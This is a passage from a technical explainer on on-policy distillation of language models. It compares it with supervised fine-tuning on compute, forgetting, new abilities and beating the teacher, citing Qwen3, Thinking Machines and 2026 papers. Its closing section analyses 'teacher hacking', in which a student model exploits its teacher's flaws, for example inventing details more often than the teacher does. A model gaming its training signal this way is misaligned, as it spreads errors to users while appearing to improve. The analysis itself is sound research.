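The central assumption is that the student can represent the expert. A model with 1.7 billion parameters probably can't reproduce everything a model with 235 billion does, in which case more demonstrations won't reduce its chance of departing from the teacher to zero. Foster and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the practical issues their comparison may not account for. The compounding-error argument is therefore strongest when the student is too weak to match its teacher or has few demonstrations. A student that could match its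 teacher might do as well with more SFT.

### Students too small to copy everything

A small student trained to cover all of its teacher's answers may write poor mixtures of them. Reverse KL lets it settle on the answers it can write well, as the committed student did in the example with answers A and B. Training on the student's own text also keeps it from using its limited capacity on prefixes it will never reach.

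The early evidence comes from two 2023 papers on models that are now very old. Gu and colleagues trained students to follow instructions, using about 12,500 prompts with human-written answers. On 500 held-out prompts, GPT-4 graded each student response and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The figures below give the students' total score as a percentage of the references' total.

| Student | SFT on human answers | Teacher's probabilities on human answers | SFT on teacher text | MiniLLM | Teacher |
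|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 55.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

Among OPT students, MiniLLM's lead over SFT on teacher text shrinks from 9.7 points to 1.2 as the students approach the size of their 13-billion-parameter teacher, which is the trend the capacity argument predicts. The GPT-2 students show no clear trend, with leads of 3.5, 1.7 and 2.7 points from smallest to largest.

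Gu and colleagues also tested whether the students' confidence matched their accuracy. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the LLaMA student got 66.5 percent right after SFT on teacher text and 89.7 percent with MiniLLM, compared with 93.0 percent for the teacher. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.243 after SFT and 0.099 with MiniLLM. They suspect that forward KL pushes probability onto answers the teacher would rarely give.

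MiniLLM also reports that reverse and forward KL performed about equally when the reference answer had five tokens or fewer, and that its method did better on longer ones. Its explanation is that a small student can cover nearly all the good short answers. Compounding errors would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Committing to a few answers can make a model's responses less varied. Gu and colleagues measured almost no loss of variety with MiniLLM, as 99.0 percent of the four-word sequences in its responses were distinct, compared with 99.5 percent after SFT. But they didn't measure how much the responses to a single prompt differed, arguing that one correct response is enough for many uses. Tests that allow several attempts per problem, known as pass@k, are a better check for lost variety.

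Agarwal and colleagues compared GKD with older distillation methods on three tasks, using a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, GKD's gain over the initial student was 2.1 times the gain from baseline distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on grade-school arithmetic.

Mode-seeking can't explain these gains, because the headline comparison used GKD with forward KL on summarisation and arithmetic, and on translation with a Jensen–Shannon divergence with $\beta = 0.1$, which behaves much like forward KL. One baseline also minimised forward KL to the teacher's probabilities, but on the dataset's reference answers, so its main difference from GKD was the source of the training text. Agarwal and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for training on the student's own responses,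 but no evidence for reverse KL.

Developers can also sample at a lower temperature to get some of the benefit of mode-seeking without changing the training. Agarwal and colleagues found that the quality gap between divergences was largest at a temperature of 1 and narrowed as they lowered it. An SFT student that spreads its probability too widely may therefore produce much better outputs at a low temperature.

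### Compute

The best-known comparison of training compute comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The developers trained their flagship models in four stages, two of them with reinforcement learning, and then distilled large models into six smaller ones. They first used SFT to train each small model on teacher responses. The small model then generated its own responses, and they trained its logits towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

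For one small student they also ran reinforcement learning from the same kind of SFT starting point. Thinking Machines reprints the results, which cover a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond):

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on teacher text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
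| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better student than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the GPU hours. Its lead on AIME was 6.8 points, or about two of the 30 problems set each year. The developers averaged 64 attempts at each problem.

The 1,800 hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning. That matters less when several students share one teacher or when the developer needs the large model anyway. The table has a bigger gap for the comparison with SFT, because it doesn't include a student trained on teacher text for another 1,800 hours. On-policy distillation added 19.4 points to an SFT student, but more SFT would presumably have added something too.

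Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B-Base as the student. SFT on 400,000 prompts, with responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent in about 150 steps. The company estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent. It did not run this longer SFT, but extrapolated from the first 400,000 prompts, over which each doubling of the data added about the same number of points.

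The table gives the computation in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The second row is four times the first, so it appears to cover only the 1.6 million extra prompts.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| More SFT, reaching about 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation, reaching 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The claimed 9- to 30-fold saving in compute depends on whether the teacher's responses already exist. If they do, more SFT takes 15 units of compute and on-policy distillation takes 1.66, a ratio of 9. If the teacher still has to write them, SFT takes 49 units and the ratio is 30. Thinking Machines also reports an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, because the teacher can score a response in parallel and scoring therefore takes few GPU hours in practice.

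All these ratios count only the training from 60 percent onward. A developer who begins with the base model also has to train on the first 400,000 prompts with either method. Including that training on both sides reduces the saving to about 3.4 times if the teacher's responses already exist and 4.4 times if they don't, which is still large but far below 30 times.

The extrapolated baseline could be wrong in either direction. Thinking Machines calls it optimistic for SFT because the trend might stall. It notes that an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 55.5 percent after SFT on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek's own distilled version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 86 percent. DeepSeek didn't specify the number of prompts, but the score shows that large-scale distillation from teacher text can take a model of this size well past 70 percent.

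Thinking Machines changed the teacher as well as the method. The SFT responses came from QwQ-32B, but the teacher for on-policy distillation was Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model the company had first planned to use. The table still counts the compute for the larger teacher, so it overstates how much compute on-policy distillation used. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the model the student started from. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy distillation can recover the skills of a closely related model with little compute, but it provides little evidence about compressing a large model into a small one.

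In a second experiment, with an even more closely related teacher and student, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps. Counting shorter responses and smaller batches as well, Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. The estimate does not compare distillation with SFT, and the teacher still had to be trained with reinforcement learning first.

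Thinking Machines also used on-policy distillation to train a student on a single mathematics prompt. With 256 new responses at each of 20 steps, the student came close to its teacher on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on one repeated prompt often leads a model to memorise the answer, but here each new response gave the student new prefixes with new teacher probabilities. Thinking Machines didn't compare this with SFT on 5,120 teacher-written solutions to the same problem.

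The method also seems to suit cheaper forms of training. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, trailed full training by 13 percent after SFT but by only 6 percent after on-policy distillation.

### Forgetting

Training on new material often damages skills a model already has. Thinking Machines studied this while building an assistant for its staff. It started with Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions well but lacked information about the company, and fine-tuned the model on internal documents. To protect the model's chat skills, the company mixed in Qwen3-8B's own responses to general prompts. It then ran on-policy distillation on those prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

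| | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six percentage points that the model had lost on instruction following. The model's knowledge of the documents also improved, although this phase used no documents. No mixture of documents and chat preserved the original instruction-following score of 85 percent, and neither did LoRA.

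Fine-tuning a model on its own writing also made it worse. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses sampled from the same model, and every learning rate large enough to be useful lowered its instruction-following score.

The update formulas suggest why. SFT gives every token a weight of 1. If the text comes from the model itself, the updates cancel on average, but any one batch still moves the parameters slightly at random. The data are then off-policy, because they no longer come from the current model, and errors can build up, as Thinking Machines proposes. In on-policy distillation, every weight is zero when the student and teacher are identical, and if the student drifts, the weights move it back toward the teacher.

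The assistant experiment lacks a useful control: after fine-tuning on the documents, the company could have run SFT on Qwen3-8B's responses to the same general prompts used for distillation. The self-training result suggests that SFT wouldn't have fully restored the score to 85 percent, but it might have achieved part of the improvement from 79 to 83. The company also had an ideal teacher, since the earlier version of the model had exactly the skills the company wanted to restore.

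Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, report a related problem at an earlier stage of training. They trained two base models to predict the next token on the same billion tokens of mathematical web text. Llama-3.2-3B improved on two sets of mathematics problems, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base got substantially worse on both. The researchers suspect that Qwen, the stronger model, had more reasoning skill to lose.

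Zheng and colleagues' alternative uses the web text only as a source of prompts. A small helper model finds places where the next token is hard to predict. The student reads up to 1,024 tokens before such a place and writes up to 512 of its own, and a frozen teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step. The Qwen student improved on its starting scores with this method. Zheng and colleagues compared the method with training on web text without a teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much the student's own text contributed. SFT on the teacher's continuations of the same passages would have been a closer test.

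### Where SFT is still needed

A student can't learn from a token it never writes. Suppose the right answer depends on a fact that the student would state in one response in a million. In Thinking Machines' reasoning run, the student wrote about 300,000 responses, so it would probably never have stated it. Computing the reverse KL over the teacher's whole vocabulary barely helps with tokens this rare. In SFT, one example containing the missing token adds 13.8 to the loss and produces a strong update.

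This is why the assistant had to learn the documents through fine-tuning before distillation could restore its instruction-following. Thinking Machines likewise says that SFT gives new tokens some probability, and reverse KL then concentrates the student's probability on the best outputs it can already produce.

SFT can help even when the student isn't missing anything altogether. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* distilled Qwen3-4B into two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One began on-policy distillation directly, while the other first went through SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's responses and then trained on the same on-policy prompts. The second student performed better throughout training and at the end. Its likeliest tokens also overlapped more with the teacher's at the start, so the teacher's scores were easier to learn from.

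The second student had also seen 200,000 more teacher responses, so the experiment doesn't show which order works best for a fixed budget. But the direct student never caught up, which is evidence against the idea that a student can skip SFT and make up for it later.

There are also simpler reasons to stay with SFT. The developer may have only the teacher's text, or someone may have already published a large set of good responses. The training code is simpler because the student doesn't generate anything during the run. RL distillation may bring no improvement over SFT when answers are only a few words long, as in Gu and colleagues' shortest category. Foster and colleagues' results also give no general reason to expect an improvement if the student is large enough to match the teacher and demonstrations are plentiful.

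### Use in large models

Large developers mostly use on-policy distillation after SFT. Alibaba followed this two-phase recipe for five dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first phase also taught the students to switch between answering immediately and reasoning at length. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the pipeline needs only a tenth of the GPU hours required to put a small model through all four of the flagship's training stages, and it saves the effort of tuning each stage for every model size.

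The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for images and text, describes the same order for the smaller models. Xiaomi and Zhipu AI also report substantial gains from on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

By 2026 the method was no longer used only to compress large models into smaller ones. DeepSeek, for example, used it to combine the many teachers of V4.1-Flash into one student. Here the student's size matters less than whether it can learn each teacher's skill without losing the others, so the evidence on forgetting is more relevant than the older results on compression.

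## Whether the student learns new abilities or can pass its teacher

A student may learn to solve problems that it could never solve before, and it may become more accurate than the teacher that scores it, but neither result implies the other. A student that already solves most problems on some attempts can surpass its teacher just by becoming more reliable. A small student can learn to solve new problems from a very strong teacher and still remain far less accurate than that teacher.

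### Accuracy and coverage

Average accuracy can't show whether a student has learned to solve anything new. Suppose training raises a student's success rate on a problem from 1 percent to 30 percent. That is a large improvement if the student gets one attempt. But even before training, the student had a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over problems. Researchers usually sample a larger pool of $n$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

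$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the pool are all wrong. With 4 correct responses out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6 percent and pass@64 is 69 percent. When $k = n$, the formula gives 1 if the pool contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. The student's coverage is the share of problems for which the pool contains a correct response.

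Cui and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ responses, before and after on-policy distillation. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the two teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, were trained from that same model with reinforcement learning. The main test used 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, with 256 responses to each. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's average accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 percent, close to the teacher's 39.3. But the initial student caught up in coverage as $k$ grew, and with both teachers the gain had vanished at the largest values of $k$.

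With each teacher, there were still five problems that the student appeared to have learned to solve, because it solved them within 256 responses after training but not before. The researchers drew another 768 responses from the initial student on each problem and checked the solutions by hand. In seven of the ten cases, the extra responses included a correct solution. In two more, the initial student had already written a valid solution that the verifier missed. In the last, the trained student had reached the right answer through an invalid argument. In the final count, the initial student could solve 73 problems and the trained students 65 and 63, and neither trained student could solve a problem that the initial student could not.

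The drop from 73 is weak evidence that training made any problems unsolvable. Only the initial student got extra attempts, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the gap. Allowing 1,024 attempts is also a generous test of what a student can already do. If the student solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training and half the time afterwards, coverage doesn't change, but anyone using the model would see a new ability.

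### What the student can build from its own samples

The result fits how on-policy distillation works. The method barely trains tokens that the student never writes, so it mostly shifts probability among responses the student already produces. SFT can instead supply missing steps from the teacher's text, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a teacher's written reasoning extended coverage.

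The argument is stronger for single tokens than for whole solutions. Suppose a proof takes 20 decisions and the student gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 30 billion attempts, so a verifier would almost never have a success to reward. But the student makes each right choice often enough for the teacher's token scores to reinforce it, provided the student can still practice later decisions after a mistake. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95 percent, the student completes the proof 36 percent of the time.

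Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested something close to this with artificial arithmetic. Each "fact" was a table of random digits giving the result of combining any two digits, so a model could only memorise it. Each "skill" was a way of combining results. In a chain, each step uses the previous result, while in a tree the model must work out separate branches, remember their results and combine them later. The initial student knew 20 tables and could follow chains. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could also solve trees.

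Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students of the tree teacher solved an average of 79.1 percent of trees with shapes that neither they nor the teacher had seen in training. When the teacher was a copy of the initial student, the figure was 0.7 percent. Facts transferred much less well. Students of the other teacher answered 13.1 percent of questions about the new tables, and 15.7 percent with 32 attempts.

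Those students trained with reverse KL. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11 to 54 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 33 to 94 percent for Gemma-2-2B. The results were almost the same when the prefixes came from the teacher. The student hardly ever writes the missing digits, and forward KL raises the probability of such rare tokens much faster than reverse KL does.

The same split appeared with real questions. On 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, a Qwen3-4B student scored 11.3 percent before distillation and 9.6 percent after, although its teacher scored 84.6 percent. On competition mathematics, with a different teacher, the student improved from 17.4 to 23.9 percent.

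Tang and Yang's result doesn't strictly contradict the coverage experiment. Their Qwen3-4B student already solved 1.8 percent of the unfamiliar trees before distillation, and with a thousand attempts it might have solved many more. Still, going from almost never solving them to solving them about four times in five is a new skill for practical purposes. The teachers also differed. Tang and Yang gave theirs a specific skill that the student lacked, while Cui and colleagues' teachers came from reinforcement learning on the student's own starting model, which may have made them more reliable without giving them any new abilities to pass on.

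Larger teachers give a better test of whether students learn new abilities, and the results are mixed. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters and sampled up to 48 responses per problem. For most students, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) changed by about 10 percentage points or less, averaged over three benchmarks. At most an eighth of a student's gain in accuracy came from problems it had never solved before training.

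There were two clear exceptions. The 0.6-billion-parameter student, trained to answer without a long reasoning phase, went from 74.5 to 94.5 percent coverage on a set of GSM8K problems as it learned to write its answers down. When the 4-billion-parameter student reasoned at length, its coverage of the 30 AIME 2026 problems rose from 40 to 70 percent. It may already have been able to solve some of those nine extra problems, since 48 attempts at a problem with a 1 percent success rate will all fail more often than not. Tang and Yang also point to Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint left it unchanged.

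So the claim that on-policy distillation never adds abilities is too strong. It is most accurate for isolated facts and when the teacher can do little that the student can't. Most of the evidence comes from small student models and from problems with short, checkable answers.

### The teacher's performance as a ceiling

With a single teacher, the reverse KL is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, so training moves the student towards the teacher's accuracy, not beyond it. Small students usually stop well short. In *Solving Without Stopping*, when students answered without a long reasoning phase, the largest reached 92 percent of the teacher's accuracy, the next 74 percent and the smallest 55 percent. A weak teacher can also limit a student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student with four teachers and found that it learned quickly from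 the weaker ones but soon stopped improving, especially on hard problems.

A student can nevertheless pass its teacher while learning to copy it. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83 percent of the time, so it succeeds 69 percent of the time. The student starts out getting the first right 99 percent of the time and the second only 10 percent, so it succeeds 9.9 percent of the time. Training moves both rates towards 83 percent. If the second rises much faster than the first falls, the student is good at both decisions for a while. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the student's success rate could peak at 82 percent before settling at the teacher's 69, even though the student moves closer to the teacher throughout. They chose the learning speeds to illustrate the effect.

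Student models acting as agents showed the same rise and fall. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a small Gemma student rose from 16.5 percent to 82.8, then fell to 73.7 by the end. Its 31-billion-parameter teacher scored 68.9. A Qwen student with 2 billion parameters peaked at 86.1 percent and ended at 80.7, just above its teacher's 80.0. The researchers picked the peaks using test results, which makes them look slightly too high, but 9 of 11 runs with several distillation methods followed this pattern.

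The students' lead over their teachers came from tasks the teacher usually failed. Each student solved 57 percent of those tasks at its peak, but by the end of training the two solved only 31 and 39 percent. The teacher's probabilities don't depend on whether an action worked, so training kept suppressing successful actions to which the teacher gave low probabilities. Zhong and colleagues prevented much of the decline by protecting those actions, which requires checking whether the task succeeded in addition to using the teacher's scores.

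### Setting a target beyond the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, change the target so that copying the teacher is no longer optimal. Their method, ExOPD, starts by adding a third model, the reference, to the ordinary objective:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

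This changes nothing yet, because the reference cancels out. But the objective now looks like reinforcement learning. The first term is a reward for responses that the teacher favours more than the reference does. The second, averaged over the student's samples, is a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $L$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[L\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-L}\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)^{L}}{\pi_\theta(y)}\Big]$$

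The right-hand side is a negative KL divergence plus a constant, so it is highest when

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-L}\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)^{L}$$

Setting $L = 0$ gives the reference, and setting $L = 1$ gives the teacher. Values in between blend the two, and values above 1 continue past the teacher in the same direction.

Suppose the reference gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The teacher has multiplied the odds of the first answer by 4. With $L = 1.25$, the multiplier becomes $4^{1.25}$, or about 5.7, which gives probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.15. The method amplifies the teacher's change from the reference, so it can also make the teacher's preferred answer less likely than the teacher does. If the reference had given the first answer 0.9, the teacher's 0.8 would be a decrease, and the new target would be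 lower still, at about 0.77.

In training, the change adds one term to each token's advantage, as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) shows:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} + (L-1)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

All probabilities here are conditional on the prompt and prefix. If the two answers are single tokens, a student that has copied the teacher gets advantages of +0.12 and −0.23, so training continues to change it. When the student's probabilities for the two answers reach 0.85 and 0.15, both advantages are about +0.06. Equal advantages cancel, so the expected update is zero.

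There is reason to hope that going further in this direction improves a model. If the teacher was trained from the reference by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and training reached the optimum, the log-ratio equals the original reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. Multiplying the log-ratio by 1.25 then gives the model that the same training would have produced with a penalty 20 percent weaker. But Yang and colleagues trained their own teachers with no KL penalty, so this explanation is only approximate for their experiments.

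The main student was Qwen3-4B without its long reasoning mode. Separate runs of reinforcement learning on the same model produced one teacher for mathematics and one for code. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks. The last two columns use teachers trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 for mathematics and 300 for code.

| | Maths | Code | Maths, longer-trained teacher | Code, longer-trained teacher |
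|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| ExOPD, $L = 1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

ExOPD beat the teacher in all four columns, but not by much. Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after trying several values on these benchmarks, which probably inflates the results in the first two columns. In mathematics, the lead over the teacher fell from 2.0 points to 0.3 when the teacher had trained for longer. One explanation is that using 1.25 produces some of the gains that further reinforcement learning would have produced. However, another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the original mathematics teacher only to 46.9, while ExOPD reached 48.0 in 50 steps of distillation.

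When the teacher was a much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B model, ExOPD improved the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3, still far below the teacher's 59.7. ExOPD changes the student's training target, which doesn't help a student that lacks the capacity to reach it. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports a similar benefit of 1.1 to 1.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

ExOPD needs an extra forward pass through the reference model, and its students write longer responses. At $L = 1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may start to exploit tokens whose log-ratios are large only because of errors in the two models. With a larger teacher, they got better results by using the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning as the reference, but developers often don't release that version, and running it takes more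 compute.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak teacher's final probabilities are a poor target for a stronger student. The change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher may still be useful. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use that change as the reward and penalise the student for moving away from its own starting point. The optimum of their method, Direct-OPD, is

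$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher, after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{teacher, before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_{\text{student}}$ is the student before training and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while reinforcement learning raised the teacher from 0.4 to 0.6. Ordinary distillation would pull the student down to 0.6. The teacher's odds rose by a factor of 2.25, and applying that factor to the student's odds with $\alpha = 1$ raises its probability to 0.95.

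In the Direct-OPD experiments, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher from 28.5 to 51.3 percent on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7 percent. Ordinary on-policy distillation from this teacher lowered the student's score to about 50 percent, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1. With the same teacher, Direct-OPD also raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5 to 77.6 percent and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 58.3. All three students finished above the teacher's 51.3 percent.

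The method could reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning on large models. In Feng and colleagues' setup, 1,500 steps on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the smaller model's result to the larger one took about 4 more hours on 8 GPUs. Training the smaller model and transferring the result used roughly half the GPU hours of training the larger model directly, and produced a more accurate model for the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

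The reward is less reliable on text that both versions of the teacher find improbable, because the log-ratio of their probabilities can be large and meaningless. Training on responses of 2,000 tokens gave better results than training on 6,000, even though the longer responses moved the student further in the teacher's direction. The best penalty strength varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward didn't always come with higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training according to the sign of the average reward.

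Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, compared both methods with their own, which limits how far the target can move from the teacher at each prefix. A fixed $L$ sets no such limit. With $L = 1.25$, a token twice as likely under the teacher as under the reference gets an extra factor of 1.2 before rescaling. A rare token with probability 0.0001 under the reference and 0.01 under the teacher gets a factor of 3.2, although its log-ratio may be much less reliable. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

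| Teacher and student | Before | On-policy distillation | ExOPD | Direct-OPD | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to 4B-Base | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B to 1.7B-Base | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8B-Base | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

ExOPD did better than ordinary distillation in two settings and worse in the third. The limit seems to help, since removing it from D²-OPD in the first setting lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3. Removing the push beyond the teacher lowered it to 34.2. Fang and colleagues trained each student only once, so small differences in the table mean little. None of these students came close to its teacher, which suggests that a target beyond the teacher can strengthen the training signal even for students that never reach it.

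## What counts as exploiting a teacher

A student can get steadily closer to its teacher while moving away from the behaviour the teacher was supposed to pass on. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. They start from the fact that a teacher only approximates some target, such as the responses an expert would write. Let $p_s^{(k)}$ be the student's distribution over responses after $k$ training steps, $p_t$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the target. Teacher hacking occurs when, as $k$ grows,

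$$\text{dist}\big(p_s^{(k)},\,p_t\big)\ \text{decreases}\quad\text{while}\quad\text{dist}\big(p_s^{(k)},\,\rho\big)\ \text{increases}$$

The distance can be forward KL, reverse KL or another measure of the same kind.

Suppose an expert would answer "yes" to a borderline question 70 percent of the time, the teacher 80 percent and the untrained student 50 percent. As the student moves from 50 to 70 percent, it gets closer to both the teacher and the expert. From 70 to 80 percent, it still gets closer to the teacher but moves away from the expert. A plot of its distance to the expert against its distance to the teacher is therefore U-shaped.

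This student meets the definition of teacher hacking just by copying its teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues also describe teacher hacking as exploiting the teacher's imperfections, which suggests something worse than copying them, but the formula doesn't distinguish between exploiting and copying.

### Overfitting, copying and exploitation

In this invented example, a teacher writes news summaries, and 10 percent of them contain a made-up detail. Three students train on its summaries.

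| | KL to teacher, training articles | KL to teacher, new articles | Student summaries with a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 12 → 4 | 12 → 15 | 15% → 25% |
| Copying | 12 → 4 | 12 → 5 | 5% → 10% |
| Exploitation | 12 → 4 | 12 → 5 | 15% → 40% |

The overfitted student has memorised the teacher's summaries and matches the teacher less well on articles it hasn't seen. Tiapkin and colleagues rule out overfitting by measuring both distances on held-out prompts.

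The other two students also match the teacher better on new articles. The copying student got worse only because it started out making up fewer details than the teacher, and its rate stops rising when it reaches the teacher's. The exploiting student makes up details four times as often as the teacher. Its KL can still fall because it may match the teacher better in everything else, such as length and wording. To tell these two students apart, a developer has to look at what the teacher writes on its own.

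Reward hacking against a separate reward model differs from exploiting a teacher in where training ends up if it runs to the limit. Suppose a reward model gives accurate summaries 8 and summaries full of figures 9, whether or not the figures are right. The policy with the highest reward always writes summaries full of figures. In distillation, reverse KL is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, including its faults and how often they occur. A student that is much worse than its teacher therefore hasn't reached the minimum.

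This protection disappears if the developer leaves the student's own log-probability out of the advantage, because the student then learns to give only the teacher's single most likely response. Suppose the teacher gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer in three different wordings, 20 percent each. An exact copy of the teacher would be right 60 percent of the time, but this student would always give the wrong answer.

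### The oracle experiment

Normally nobody can measure the distance to the target, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a model as the ground truth. This oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers and students were T5 models with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters.

The oracle first wrote responses to between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts, depending on the task, and the teacher and student both went through SFT on these responses. After that, the student learned only from the teacher, training to match its full next-token probabilities, usually with forward KL. This stage used 200,000 prompts for summarising news, 450,000 for translating English into German and 500,000 for following instructions. It ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the prompts.

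In the main comparison, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student on text from one of three sources: a single response per prompt that the teacher wrote in advance, new responses that the teacher wrote for every batch, or new responses that the student wrote for every batch.

With the fixed responses, the summarising student kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out articles, but its distance to the oracle fell and then rose slightly. Judging by the plots, that distance reached a low of about 18.8 and then rose by no more than about one unit. With new responses from either model, the distance to the oracle kept falling, to about 17. The results differed in the same way on the other two tasks, and when training used reverse KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence.

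Results were less clear for other model sizes. With the largest teacher and the smallest student, the distance to the teacher rose slightly on held-out prompts, and Tiapkin and colleagues classify that run as ordinary overfitting. With the middle-sized teacher, the distance levelled off, and they count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance to fall.

Mixing in some fresh text prevented most of the harm. When the student generated 10 percent of the batches, its distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50 percent the effect was gone. Stopping after one to three epochs also avoided it.

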